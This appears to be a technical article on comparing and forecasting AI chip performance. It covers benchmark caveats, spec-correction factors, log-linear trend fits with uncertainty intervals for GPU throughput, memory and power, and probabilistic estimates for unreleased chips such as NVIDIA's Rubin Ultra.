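Chip rankings can flip within days without any change in specifications, and they depend as much on the model being run as on the date. In one comparison of open-source software, the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro until 21 August 2026, when an update put the B200 ahead. For Kimi K3, the MI355X beat even the GB300 rack on performance per dollar over part of the range, but for Qwen3.5, NVIDIA's chips were over 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user.

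Larger domains aren't always better either. On MiniMax M3, a 432-billion-parameter model, eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers gave more throughput per dollar than 72-GPU racks. The model is small enough not to need a rack's memory, and the software that assigns requests to GPUs became a bottleneck.

Fast results also need an accuracy check. One SGLang set-up would have passed a test of speed alone, but a bug put cached data in the wrong place, and the model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a long prompt. After the fix, it found all 128.

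Published performance ratios between chips often combine the effects of software and number format. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that the B300 delivers 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100, but the B300 ran in FP4 and the H100 in FP8. SemiAnalysis says it compared what operators can deploy and did not run a controlled study of the silicon.

### Who runs the benchmarks

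Chipmakers are involved in all four benchmarks. MLCommons has over 125 member organisations, including the companies whose chips it tests, and these members help write the rules and review one another's results. This arrangement makes cheating harder, but it also lets each company choose which tests to enter. NVIDIA was the only company with results on every test in MLPerf Training v6.1, so the claim that it "swept every benchmark" partly reflects its decision to enter them all.

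Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis are private companies that sell research to the industry. SemiAnalysis says it spent more than $3 million on the AgentX dataset, a collection of its own staff's coding sessions. The sessions may not resemble other companies' work, but anyone can download them and check. Engineers from both NVIDIA and AMD helped with the benchmark, and SemiAnalysis has advised AMD's software team for years. Artificial Analysis keeps its full test set private so that vendors can't tune for it. AMD prefers MLPerf to benchmarks that a single organisation controls.

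A result deserves more weight if a rival had the chance to challenge it. By that standard, reviewed MLPerf results rank highest and vendors' provisional figures lowest. However, AgentX resembles agents' work more closely than MLPerf Inference's fixed questions do, so someone forecasting agent capacity may prefer AgentX even though it is less formal.

### When to correct a specification

For training and prefill, multiplying peak dense throughput by a typical utilisation gives a reasonable estimate. When comparing two chips, the specification ratio needs correcting only if the measured ratio differs from it by more than about 25%, because smaller differences are within the error of the roofline model and the variation between software versions. For serving, especially for agents, the specification ratio is only a starting point, and a fair measured ratio should replace it whenever one exists.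 A measured ratio is fair if both chips were tested on the same model, with the same speed requirement and in the same month, and someone competent tuned each chip.

The correction factor is:

$$k = \frac{\text{measured ratio}}{\text{specification ratio}}$$

The ratio of MI300X to H100 performance in BF16 is 0.86 as measured and 1.32 by specification, so $k$ is 0.65. A fleet of 100,000 MI300X chips counts as 132,000 H100-equivalents by specification and 86,000 after the correction.

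Whether to keep that correction in a forecast depends on its cause. Power limits and memory capacity do not change over a chip's life, but software gaps tend to shrink, at least while the maker still has a reason to improve the chip's software. If half of the MI300X's shortfall (on a ratio scale) came from software and later disappeared, $k$ would rise to 0.81 and the fleet would count as 107,000. Older chips may never get those software improvements. Quilici and colleagues note that neither NVIDIA nor the developers of vLLM, a popular serving program, had focused on tuning Kimi K3 for Hopper, so the model's low scores on Hopper could well be permanent.

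The measured ratio of about 41 between the GB300 and H200 is suitable for estimating how many agents existing H200s could serve in June 2026 with the software then available. A much lower ratio, perhaps 5 to 11, is better for estimating what the hardware could do if both chips received equal effort. That range comes from the specification ratio of 2.5 and the benefit of a larger domain.

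## Fitting a trend and extending it

Once every chip has a comparable figure, a forecaster can plot the figures against time and measure how fast they grow. Published estimates of the doubling time for 16-bit throughput range from 1.3 to 2.3 years. Over four years, throughput would grow eightfold at the faster rate and 3.3-fold at the slower one. The analysts all used much the same datasheets but chose different chips and counted different circuits.

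### Running the regression

The chips used to fit a trend should match what the forecast is about. Predicting NVIDIA's next flagship requires data on past flagships, while estimating what a typical buyer owns also requires data on cheaper chips.

Each chip also needs a date. Announcement dates suit a trend in chip design, first shipments suit a forecast of what customers can buy, and the start of volume production suits estimates of a chip fleet. If the lag between these dates were constant, the choice of date wouldn't affect the slope, but lists often mix different kinds of dates. Epoch AI's chip list dates the B200 to its announcement in March 2024 and the H200 to November 2024, a year after NVIDIA announced it.

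These are the dates from that list for five NVIDIA flagships, with their dense 16-bit tensor peaks in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | Date | 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 2017 | 125 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 989 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2,250 |
| B300 | August 2025 | 2,500 |

Constant percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the analyst regresses the logarithm of the peak, $y$, on the date, $t$, in years:

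$$\ln y = a + bt \qquad\qquad b = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(\ln y-\overline{\ln y})}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}$$

Without the logarithm, the newest chips would dominate the fit simply because their numbers are so large. The slope converts to an annual growth rate $g$ and a doubling time $T$:

$$g = e^{b}-1 \qquad\qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

For growth of 36% a year, $b$ is ln 1.36, or 0.307, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.307, or about 2.3 years. For the five flagships, $b$ is 16.5 ÷ 41.7, or 0.397, so growth is 49% a year and the doubling time is 1.75 years.

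Moving the B200's date nine months later, to December 2024, roughly when it began shipping in quantity, changes the doubling time only slightly, to 1.81 years. Dates matter far more when an analyst compares just two chips. Between the H100 and the B200, the same shift lengthens the doubling time from 1.3 to 1.9 years.

### Putting an interval around the slope

A bootstrap estimates how much the slope depends on which chips are in the sample. The analyst randomly draws as many chips as the dataset holds, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst refits the line to about a thousand such samples and reports the range containing the middle 90% of the doubling times. With the five flagships, a sample with the B200 twice and no B300 gives a doubling time of 1.58 years, and one with the B300 twice and no B200 gives 1.85.

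Five chips are too few for this to work well, because they can form only 126 different samples. In five of those, one chip fills every place and the line has no slope at all. A formula is safer here. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the delta method, which converts the standard error of the slope into one for the doubling time:

$$\text{SE}(T) = \frac{\ln 2}{b^2}\,\text{SE}(b)$$

The slope's ordinary standard error is 0.034, which converts to 0.15 years. The 90% interval, which allows for the small sample, is 1.4 to 2.1 years.

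The interval for a future chip is even wider, because individual chips scatter around the line. The line, extended to September 2026, predicts 4,600 trillion operations per second, with a 90% prediction interval of 2,300 to 9,100. Rubin, at 4,000, is 13% below the central forecast.

Larger datasets can produce intervals that are too narrow. The 102 GPUs in the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues include 16 Ampere models, but many of these are variants of the same few dies, so they are not 16 independent data points. Resampling whole generations instead of single products would give a more realistic range.

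### The published rates

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). It draws on 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that machine learning researchers commonly used, plus 1,948 general GPUs for comparison. Throughput doubled every 2.3 years, with a bootstrapped 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6. Memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, with intervals of three to six years for capacity and three to five for bandwidth.

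That throughput trend was for 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose circuits. Epoch AI had 16-bit tensor figures for only eight chips and didn't fit a line to them. Instead, it estimated that switching a chip from ordinary 32-bit to 16-bit tensor arithmetic raised its speed about eightfold on average, and 15-fold on the H100.

Epoch AI has since extended the data in its hardware database, which now covers more than 180 accelerators. A chip qualifies if developers used it to train a notable model or if major cloud companies rent it out for machine learning. The updated trend for 16-bit performance is growth of 36% a year, which again gives a doubling time of 2.3 years.

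Del Sozzo and colleagues found much faster growth when they studied NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs alone. They fitted one set of lines to all 102 models released from 2007 to 2025 and another to 18 of them, the best performer in each year with a known price. The table compares doubling times in years:

| Metric | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 102 NVIDIA GPUs, 2007–2025 | Best 18 of the 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
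| 32-bit throughput | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 16-bit throughput | – | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Memory capacity | 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Release price | – | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Rated power | No clear trend | 15 | 8.5 |

16-bit throughput grew by 62% a year across all 102 GPUs and by 69% a year among the best 18. Counting sparse figures raises the rate for all 102 to 73%.

### Why the estimates differ

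Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to Epoch AI giving weight to many chips that few AI companies use and separating general-purpose circuits from tensor cores. Their own series uses the tensor-core figure for any chip that has one. They argue that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the die, so a fair measure of progress should reflect how NVIDIA allocates that space.

Fitting a trend is a reasonable way to describe the past, but it builds one-time gains into the slope. The first GPU in the dataset did 0.35 trillion operations per second in 2007 and the last did 2,250 trillion in 2025, a gain of about 6,400-fold, or 63% a year. For GPUs released before 2016, the "16-bit" figure is the 32-bit one, because they had no faster 16-bit circuits. Moving to true 16-bit arithmetic contributed a factor of two, and introducing tensor cores contributed a factor of about four. Without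 those two gains, the increase is about 800-fold, or 45% a year.

One-time switches therefore explain roughly 18 of the 27 percentage points between 63% and Epoch AI's 36%. The rest probably comes from the choice of chips.

The list Epoch AI published with its lower figure, the 36% trend, mixes two kinds of speed in the column for ordinary FP16. It gives the H100 SXM's general-purpose speed, 130 trillion operations per second, but the B200's tensor speed, 2,200 trillion. An analyst who fits a line to that column would see a 17-fold jump in 18 months that never happened. It is safer to use only tensor figures and start in 2017.

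### How the sample moves the slope

Refitting the flagship line with different chips shows how much these choices matter. The fits that include Rubin assume it shipped in September 2026.

| Chips in the fit | Format | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) to B300 | 16-bit | 62% | 1.4 |
| V100 to B200 | 16-bit | 53% | 1.6 |
| V100 to B300 | 16-bit | 49% | 1.7 |
| V100 to Rubin | 16-bit | 47% | 1.8 |
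| H100 to Rubin | 16-bit | 38% | 2.1 |
| V100 to Rubin | Each chip's fastest floating-point format | 89% | 1.1 |

Starting one chip earlier, with the P100, is enough to reproduce the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, because the P100 has no tensor cores. Mixing number formats has the largest effect. The last row counts 4-bit arithmetic for the newest chips and 16-bit for the oldest, so the trend it shows can't continue for long.

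Whether the best GPUs improve faster than GPUs overall depends on what "best" means. An earlier study by Epoch AI covered 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, including many consumer cards. Throughput doubled every 2.3 years across the full set, but took 2.7 years to double in a subset with the best performance per dollar each month. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose their best GPUs by average speed in three formats, and those improved faster than their full set.

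The same Epoch AI study found a doubling time of 2.0 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning. Part of the faster growth probably came from a change in buying habits. Early researchers used middling GPUs and later ones bought the best available, so the trend would have risen even if no GPU had improved. A list of "chips used for AI" has this bias if buyers' budgets grew over time.

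An even broader sample gives slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their estimate of 51% annual growth in 32-bit throughput with the 23% estimated by the economist Martin Baily and co-authors, whose data included laptop and desktop GPUs and left out tensor cores.

### Testing the 2023 trends on Rubin

The table starts from the H100 and applies the 2023 doubling times, 2.3 years for throughput and four years for memory. Rubin comes about four years after the H100, so the memory trend predicts a twofold gain. Throughput is in trillions of operations per second.

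| Metric | H100 | Forecast for 2026 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose | 67 | 224 | 130 | 0.6 |
| 16-bit, tensor | 989 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 1.2 |
| 8-bit, tensor | 1,979 | 6,600 | 17,500 | 2.6 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 160 | 288 | 1.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 6.7 | 19.2 | 2.9 |

The forecast was close for 16-bit speed, although Epoch AI had fitted the trend to 32-bit speed. For 32-bit, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7. NVIDIA put most of its new silicon into narrower formats, so 32-bit speed rose slowly and 8-bit speed rose much faster than the trend.

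The bandwidth forecast was far too low. Even the fast end of its interval, a doubling every three years, gives only 8.4 TB/s, despite starting from the H100, which had the highest bandwidth of any chip in the 2023 dataset. NVIDIA originally planned 22 TB/s for Rubin, and its architecture article still lists that as the peak. Measured against that figure, the forecast's error would be a factor of 3.3.

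The trend held for the H200, which is dated November 2024 and has 4.8 TB/s, almost exactly the 4.9 TB/s that the trend gives for that month. Blackwell then rose above the trend, reaching about 8 TB/s by joining two dies in one package, which left room for more memory stacks around them. Rubin kept the two dies and moved to HBM4, a new generation of stacked memory with a connection twice as wide as its predecessor's. Rubin has eight memory stacks supplying 2.4 TB/s each, compared with the H100's five supplying 0.67 TB/s each.

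Memory bandwidth can jump when chips adopt a new type of memory. When NVIDIA first used stacked memory in 2016, the bandwidth of its fastest data-centre GPU rose from 333 to 732 GB/s in one generation. A smooth trend line through such jumps overestimates bandwidth late in one memory generation and underestimates it early in the next. The date of the next memory standard is therefore probably more useful for forecasting bandwidth than the slope of the line.

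The rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues produce different errors. Extending the H100's figures by four years at their all-GPU rates gives 6,900 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 70% too high, and 7.6 TB/s of bandwidth, which is still less than half of Rubin's. This test is easier for their rates because their data run to 2025 and already include Blackwell.

### Better dies or bigger packages

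Rubin has four times the H100's 16-bit throughput. NVIDIA lists 224 SMs across Rubin's two dies. If each SM does 8,192 operations per cycle in 16-bit formats, as a Blackwell SM does, the clock must be about 2,180 MHz to reach that throughput.

| Source of the gain | H100 | Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per package | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| SMs per die | 132 | 112 | 0.85 |
| 16-bit operations per cycle per SM | 4,096 | 8,192 | 2.00 |
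| Tensor clock (MHz) | 1,830 | ≈2,180 | 1.19 |
| Total | | | 4.04 |

Half of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from using a second die. Each die is only twice as fast as the H100's, so performance per die grew 19% a year, a doubling time of almost four years.

The second die also needs power. The H100 is rated at 700 W, and NVIDIA has assumed 1,800 W for Rubin in its performance projections:

| Metric | Gain per package | Gain per die | Gain per watt |
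|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit throughput | 8.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

An operator with a fixed power supply therefore gets much less from the upgrade than the package ratings suggest. At this pace, 16-bit performance per watt took about six years to double.

Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times the H100's 80 billion, but its 16-bit throughput grew by slightly less than that. Its 16-bit throughput per transistor is therefore slightly lower than the H100's. Nearly all of the architectural improvement went into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

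### Normalising by watt, area and dollar

Dividing by power, silicon area or price removes growth that comes from simply building or buying more hardware. If performance grows at rate $g$ and the chosen cost grows at rate $c$, performance per unit of cost grows at:

$$\frac{1+g}{1+c}-1$$

Power is the easiest of the three to use, since nearly every datasheet gives a rating. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Growth of 40% a year for four years would take that to 5.4 trillion, but Rubin reaches only about 2.2 trillion. A user who switched to 8-bit arithmetic during that time gained a factor of 3.4 in efficiency, much closer to the 3.8 that 40% a year implies.

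A power trend fitted to all chips predicts flagship power poorly. Of the 102 NVIDIA GPUs, 60 are rated between 200 and 300 W, because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 W without special cabling. Time explains 16% of the variation in rated power across the full set, compared with 73% among the best 18. Extending the all-GPU trend of 4.6% a year from the H100 gives about 840 W for its 2026 successor, less than half of Rubin's rated power.

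Silicon area helps distinguish gains due to better circuits from gains due to larger chips. A single die can't exceed about 858 mm², the largest area that chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure, and the H100's die is already 814 mm². NVIDIA says both Rubin dies are at this limit. If each is about 850 mm², Rubin's 16-bit throughput per square millimetre is 1.9 times the H100's. Area figures are getting harder to find, though, and Del Sozzo and colleagues couldn't obtain one for the B300.

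Performance per dollar is the most useful measure for a buyer, but price data is the least reliable. NVIDIA typically doesn't announce official retail prices for its top data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate privately. Del Sozzo and colleagues found usable prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs, and inferred the B300's price from that of a whole server platform. Based on those prices, 16-bit throughput per dollar grew by 41% a year, compared with 62% for throughput alone.

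To fill in missing prices for chips that companies only rent out, such as Google's TPUs, Epoch AI's 2023 study used Google Cloud's rental prices on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% was profit. It spread purchase costs over two years and adjusted all prices for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. Doing so, at around 2.5% a year, would raise their estimate of growth in 16-bit throughput per dollar from 41% to about 44.5% a year.

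Price errors distort estimates of annual growth most when the trend covers a short period. Suppose a large customer paid the price the analyst assumed for the older chip but 30% less than assumed for the newest one. The newest chip's performance per dollar is then 43% higher than the analyst calculated. Correcting the error adds about two percentage points to annual growth if the trend covers 18 years, and about nine if it covers four.

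The number format can also change which chip ranks higher on performance per dollar. In the 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best 32-bit performance per dollar of any chip. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 was about ten times as good per dollar in 4-bit integer arithmetic. Neither result is much of a guide to performance in a data centre, where a gaming card's small memory and slow links would limit it.

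### When to leave the straight line

Analysts who extend a straight line assume that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace. The forecast is most reliable one or two generations ahead, while the same kinds of improvement are still available. For longer forecasts, an analyst can model each source of growth separately and cap each one.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* did this in 2022 with data on 1,948 GPUs. It tested many features and found that two explained almost all of the growth in 32-bit throughput: the size of the transistors and the number of cores. In simplified form:

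$$\log P = c + \alpha_1 \log(\text{cores}) - \alpha_2 \log(\text{transistor size})$$

In the model, each feature follows its historical trend until it reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking somewhere between roughly 0.7 and 3 nanometres, close to the size of a few atoms. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum near the lowest ratios in past GPUs. The lowest ratio in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest among GPUs used for machine learning was 2.4 million.

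Epoch AI drew random values for both limits and repeated the projection 1,000 times. In each run, growth slows when transistors stop shrinking (median date 2030) and stops when the second limit is reached (median date 2033). The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, excluding tensor cores.

It is too early to test the predicted date, but the lower end of the predicted performance range was too low. Epoch AI's chip list puts the BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, at 260 trillion operations per second in August 2022, while transistors were still shrinking. AMD's MI300X followed in 2023 with about 160 trillion. Both chips combine several dies in one package, which the model did not treat as a separate source of growth. Rubin also passes the lower bound, at 130 trillion, but needs two dies to do so.

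NVIDIA's performance per die has flattened sooner than the model predicted, at 67 trillion for the H100 and 65 trillion for Rubin. Rubin has about twice as many transistors per die as the H100, so this is not the plateau that Epoch AI predicted. The H100 has 16,896 general-purpose cores, or 4.7 million transistors per core. Rubin has 11.7 million per core if its SMs still have 128 such cores each. The model assumed that designers would reduce this ratio, but NVIDIA spent the extra transistors on other parts of the chip, including tensor cores.

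The limit on transistor size may still prove correct, but the model is of little use for forecasting AI performance because it leaves out tensor cores, which now do nearly all of the AI computation. A useful successor would need to forecast tensor throughput at a fixed number format, with the number of dies, the size of each die's tensor cores and the available power as separate inputs.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue, since narrower number formats and multi-die packages may soon yield smaller gains. Even a simple forecast that treats speed per die and the number of dies separately is more informative than extending a single trend line. If each die's 16-bit speed doubles again over the next four years and packages stay at two dies, a flagship in late 2030 would reach about 8,000 trillion operations per second. With four dies, as NVIDIA plans for Rubin Ultra,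 it would reach about 16,000 trillion, provided that data centres can power and cool it.

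## Estimating chips that are unreleased or poorly documented

Several outlets reported in 2026 that NVIDIA had switched Rubin Ultra from four dies to two, which would roughly halve the chip's performance. NVIDIA has said little except that its roadmap is on track. Before the datasheet is released, a forecaster can check how much earlier chips' specifications changed between announcement and release, and use that to put a range around the announced figures.

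### Grading the evidence

| Evidence | What tends to be wrong | Rough 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Final datasheet | Rounding, later edits, differences between variants | ±3% |
| Preliminary datasheet | Clock and memory speeds that the maker hasn't settled | ±15% |
| Keynote roadmap | Unstated sparsity, dies counted as GPUs, placeholder memory speeds | −20% to +50% |
| Supplier and memory-standard data | Covers what a part can do, not what the chipmaker will ask of it | ±20% |
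| Analyst report | Often early on a change of design, vaguer on its size and date | ±30%, or a factor of two if the design is in doubt |
| Leak | Copying errors, and many articles repeating one source | A factor of two |

The ranges are judgements. They assume that the analyst has already converted the figure to a dense one for a single package.

Rubin's memory bandwidth went through most of these grades. Each stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data pins, so:

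$$\text{bandwidth} = \text{stacks} \times 2{,}048 \times \text{speed per pin} \div 8$$

| Date | Evidence | Speed per pin (Gbit/s) | Bandwidth with eight stacks (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Keynote | 6.3 | 13 |
| April 2025 | HBM4 standard | 8 | 16.4 |
| Before January 2026 | NVIDIA's requests to memory makers | 9 to 11 | 18.4 to 22.5 |
| January 2026 | Launch specification | 10.75 | 22 |
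| October 2026 | Revised specification | 9.375 | 19.2 |

TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) gives the keynote figure and the requests to memory makers, and ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives the last two pin speeds. This calculation could already have shown in April 2025 that 13 TB/s was low, because it required a pin speed below the standard one. The requests implied a range that included the final figure, so the supplier data was more accurate than Nvidia's own roadmap.

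Age matters as well as grade. A 2026 analyst report about Rubin Ultra's design is probably worth more than NVIDIA's 2025 keynote.

Second-hand articles can add errors. TweakTown describes the rise in Rubin's memory bandwidth to 22.2 TB/s as 10%, but the rise from 13 TB/s is 71%. The 10% is probably measured from an intermediate figure of about 20 TB/s that the article omits. The article also says Rubin's memory stacks are eight layers high, apparently confusing the number of layers with the number of stacks. Eight HBM4 layers of 3 or 4 GB each would hold 24 or 32 GB, but each Rubin stack holds 36 GB.

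### Announced and shipped figures

The table compares each maker's first announced figure with its current one and gives the ratio in brackets. Throughput figures are for dense computation, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip and announcement | Throughput | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Volume shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, March 2022 | 16-bit: 1,000 → 989 (0.99) | 80 → 80 (1.00) | 3.0 → 3.35 (1.12) | 700 → 700 (1.00) | Third quarter of 2022 → October 2022 |
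| H100 NVL, per card, March 2023 | 8-bit: 1,979 → 1,671 (0.84) | 94 → 94 (1.00) | 3.9 → 3.9 (1.00) | – | – |
| GB200, per GPU, March 2024 | 4-bit: 10,000 → ≈10,000 (1.00) | 192 → 186 (0.97) | 8 → ≈8 (1.00) | 1,200 → 1,200 (1.00) | August–October 2024 → November 2024–January 2025 |
| Rubin, March 2025 | 8-bit: 16,700 → 17,500 (1.05) | 288 → 288 (1.00) | 13 → 19.2 (1.48) | – | Second half of 2026 → August 2026 |
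| Google TPUv7, April 2025 | 8-bit: 4,614 → 4,614 (1.00) | 192 → 192 (1.00) | 7.2 → 7.4 (1.02) | – | Late 2025 → November 2025 |
| AMD MI455X, June 2025 | 4-bit: 40,000 → 40,260 (1.01) | 432 → 432 (1.00) | 19.6 → 23.3 (1.19) | – | – |

Throughput hardly changed, except for the H100 NVL. By the time a maker announces a chip, it has usually fixed the number of arithmetic units, and only the clock speed can still change. Bandwidth changed much more because memory speed depends on parts that other companies are still developing.

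The 4-bit rating of 50 PFLOPS that NVIDIA announced for Rubin in March 2025 hasn't changed, but a forecaster who took it as dense would have overestimated the chip's dense rating by 43%.

Rubin's bandwidth ratio also depends on the starting date. It is 0.87 when measured from the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware listed at the January 2026 launch. Other specifications changed separately in October. According to ServerNews, NVLink bandwidth fell from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, network bandwidth rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s, and arithmetic performance stayed the same.

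NVIDIA reduced the memory specifications of the eight-GPU Rubin server more than those of the rack. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) compares NVIDIA's June and October documents and finds that the server's memory capacity fell to 0.87 of its earlier value and its bandwidth to 0.74. Slower pins can't explain the lost capacity, but seven working stacks per GPU instead of eight would. Seven stacks hold 252 GB and supply 16.8 TB/s per GPU, or about 2.0 TB and 134 TB/s for the server, close to NVIDIA's new totals of 2 TB and 130 TB/s. The seven-stack explanation is only a guess from the arithmetic, but it suggests that a forecast for "Rubin" should name the system.

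The record for power is thin, because makers often leave it out of their roadmaps.

Release dates need a definition because a chip can be "in production" months before customers receive it in volume. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang expected Rubin to enter mass production in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Peterson's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026) dates the start of production to January 2026 and volume shipments to August, seven months later. On 21 July, NVIDIA announced that the cloud company CoreWeave had a rack running and validated. Release dates can also slip. Epoch AI estimates that H100 shipments started by October 2022, about a month after the quarter NVIDIA had promised, and Blackwell's ramp slipped by about three months.

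The table has survivorship bias because it includes only chips that reached the market or are about to. Intel cancelled its Rialto Bridge GPU in 2023 and decided in January 2025 not to sell the successor, Falcon Shores. Neither has a shipped figure to compare with the announced one, but a forecast that included them would have been wrong by the full amount it predicted for them.

### From ratios to a distribution

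A simple model multiplies the announced value $A$ by a random ratio $r$ whose logarithm follows a normal distribution:

$$X = A \times r \qquad\qquad \ln r \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

This log-normal form suits specifications because they can't be negative and because doubling and halving are errors of equal size on a log scale. The analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the mean and standard deviation of the logged ratios.

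For bandwidth, the six logged ratios are 0.11, 0, 0, 0.39, 0.02 and 0.17. Their mean is 0.116 and their standard deviation is 0.151. With so few chips, the interval for a new one should use the *t* distribution, which gives a multiplier of 2.02 for a 90% interval, and allow for error in the mean:

$$0.116 \pm 2.02 \times 0.151 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{6}} = 0.116 \pm 0.329$$

Converting back from logarithms gives a median ratio of 1.12 and a 90% interval of 0.81 to 1.56. The same steps for throughput give 0.98, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.15.

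The upward correction for bandwidth applies only to early announcements. If Rubin's ratio uses the January 2026 figure and the MI455X is excluded, all the remaining figures date from roughly nine months or less before shipment. The median ratio is then 1.00, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.23. An analyst who added 12% to Rubin's launch figure of 22 TB/s would have predicted 24.7 TB/s, which is 29% too high.

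A log-normal distribution alone can't model delay, because many chips arrive on time and a log-normal variable can't be zero. One option is to give the chip some chance of arriving within the announced window and draw any delay beyond that from a log-normal distribution. The analyst also sets a probability of cancellation and a probability for each plausible design. Six chips that weren't cancelled provide almost no evidence about these probabilities, so the analyst has to base them on judgement about the maker and on the latest reports.

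A simulation then makes the draws in this order, several thousand times:

1. Decide whether the chip ships at all.
2. Pick a design, including the number of dies and memory stacks.
3. Draw ratios for throughput and bandwidth, given that design.
4. Draw a delay, given the same design.

The order matters because specifications are correlated. A package with twice as many dies usually has about twice the arithmetic, memory and power. If the simulation picked dies and memory stacks separately, it would produce four-die chips with the memory of two-die chips. Delays can also depend on the design. Wccftech reports that changes to Rubin's specifications led NVIDIA to change the chip's heat spreader, which delayed production.

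Within one design, the analyst can link throughput ($T$) and bandwidth ($B$) with a correlation $\rho$, using two independent standard normal draws, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$\ln r_T = \mu_T + \sigma_T z_1 \qquad\qquad \ln r_B = \mu_B + \sigma_B\left(\rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_2\right)$$

The correlation in the record is about 0.6, but it comes almost entirely from Rubin and the H100 NVL, so it could easily be due to chance. It affects any quantity calculated from both specifications, such as the ridge point, but not the interval for either specification alone.

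### What physics and supply allow

Physical limits can rule out some values that a forecast based on past ratios would include. For example, both of Rubin's dies are already at the size limit for a single die, so a refresh on the same manufacturing process can gain arithmetic performance only from more dies, higher clocks or a different use of the silicon.

Power limits clock speed. VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin* gives 600 kW for the Kyber rack that NVIDIA designed for Rubin Ultra. Divided among 144 packages, that is 4.2 kW per package, including its share of the rest of the rack. Four Rubin dies would use 3.6 kW at the power NVIDIA has assumed for Rubin, leaving 0.6 kW for processors, switches and losses. The original four-die design therefore had little room for higher clock speeds than Rubin's.

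For memory, the pin formula gives bandwidth, and capacity is the number of stacks times the layers per stack times the gigabytes per layer. A stack with fewer layers holds less but has the same number of pins, so it can keep the same bandwidth.

Supply shortages can keep a chip below its physical limits. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is testing versions of Rubin Ultra with much less stacked memory because of a worsening shortage. A forecast for 2027 should therefore account for what memory makers can deliver to NVIDIA in volume, as well as what their fastest samples can do.

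### A forecast for Rubin Ultra

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the latest roadmap, from NVIDIA's November 2026 earnings call, schedules Rubin Ultra for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028. Interim chief executive Colette Kress said in NVIDIA's results that the roadmap was on track. Neither statement commits NVIDIA to a die count or memory capacity.

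The detailed figures date from March 2025, when NVIDIA announced a rack with 5 EFLOPS (millions of trillions of operations per second) in 8-bit formats and 4,600 TB/s of memory bandwidth. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) describes the rack as having 576 GPUs, but this counts individual dies, and each package contains four. Dividing the rack's figures by 144 packages gives about 34,700 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 32 TB/s per package. Each package was also to have 16 memory stacks holding 1 TB in total.

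Reports since then have cast doubt on nearly all of this:

- **Dies.** Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die package for a two-die one about half as powerful. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* cites Taiwan's Commercial Times for the same change and suggests that the larger package was too much for TSMC's packaging technology.
- **Memory.** NVIDIA was testing versions with 192 or 256 GB, some with fewer than 16 stacks and with HBM4 in place of the newer HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, which relays The Information. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports a move from 12 layers per stack to eight.
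- **Rack.** James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cites SemiAnalysis on problems with the rack's central circuit board. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact, without saying whether the rack was late.

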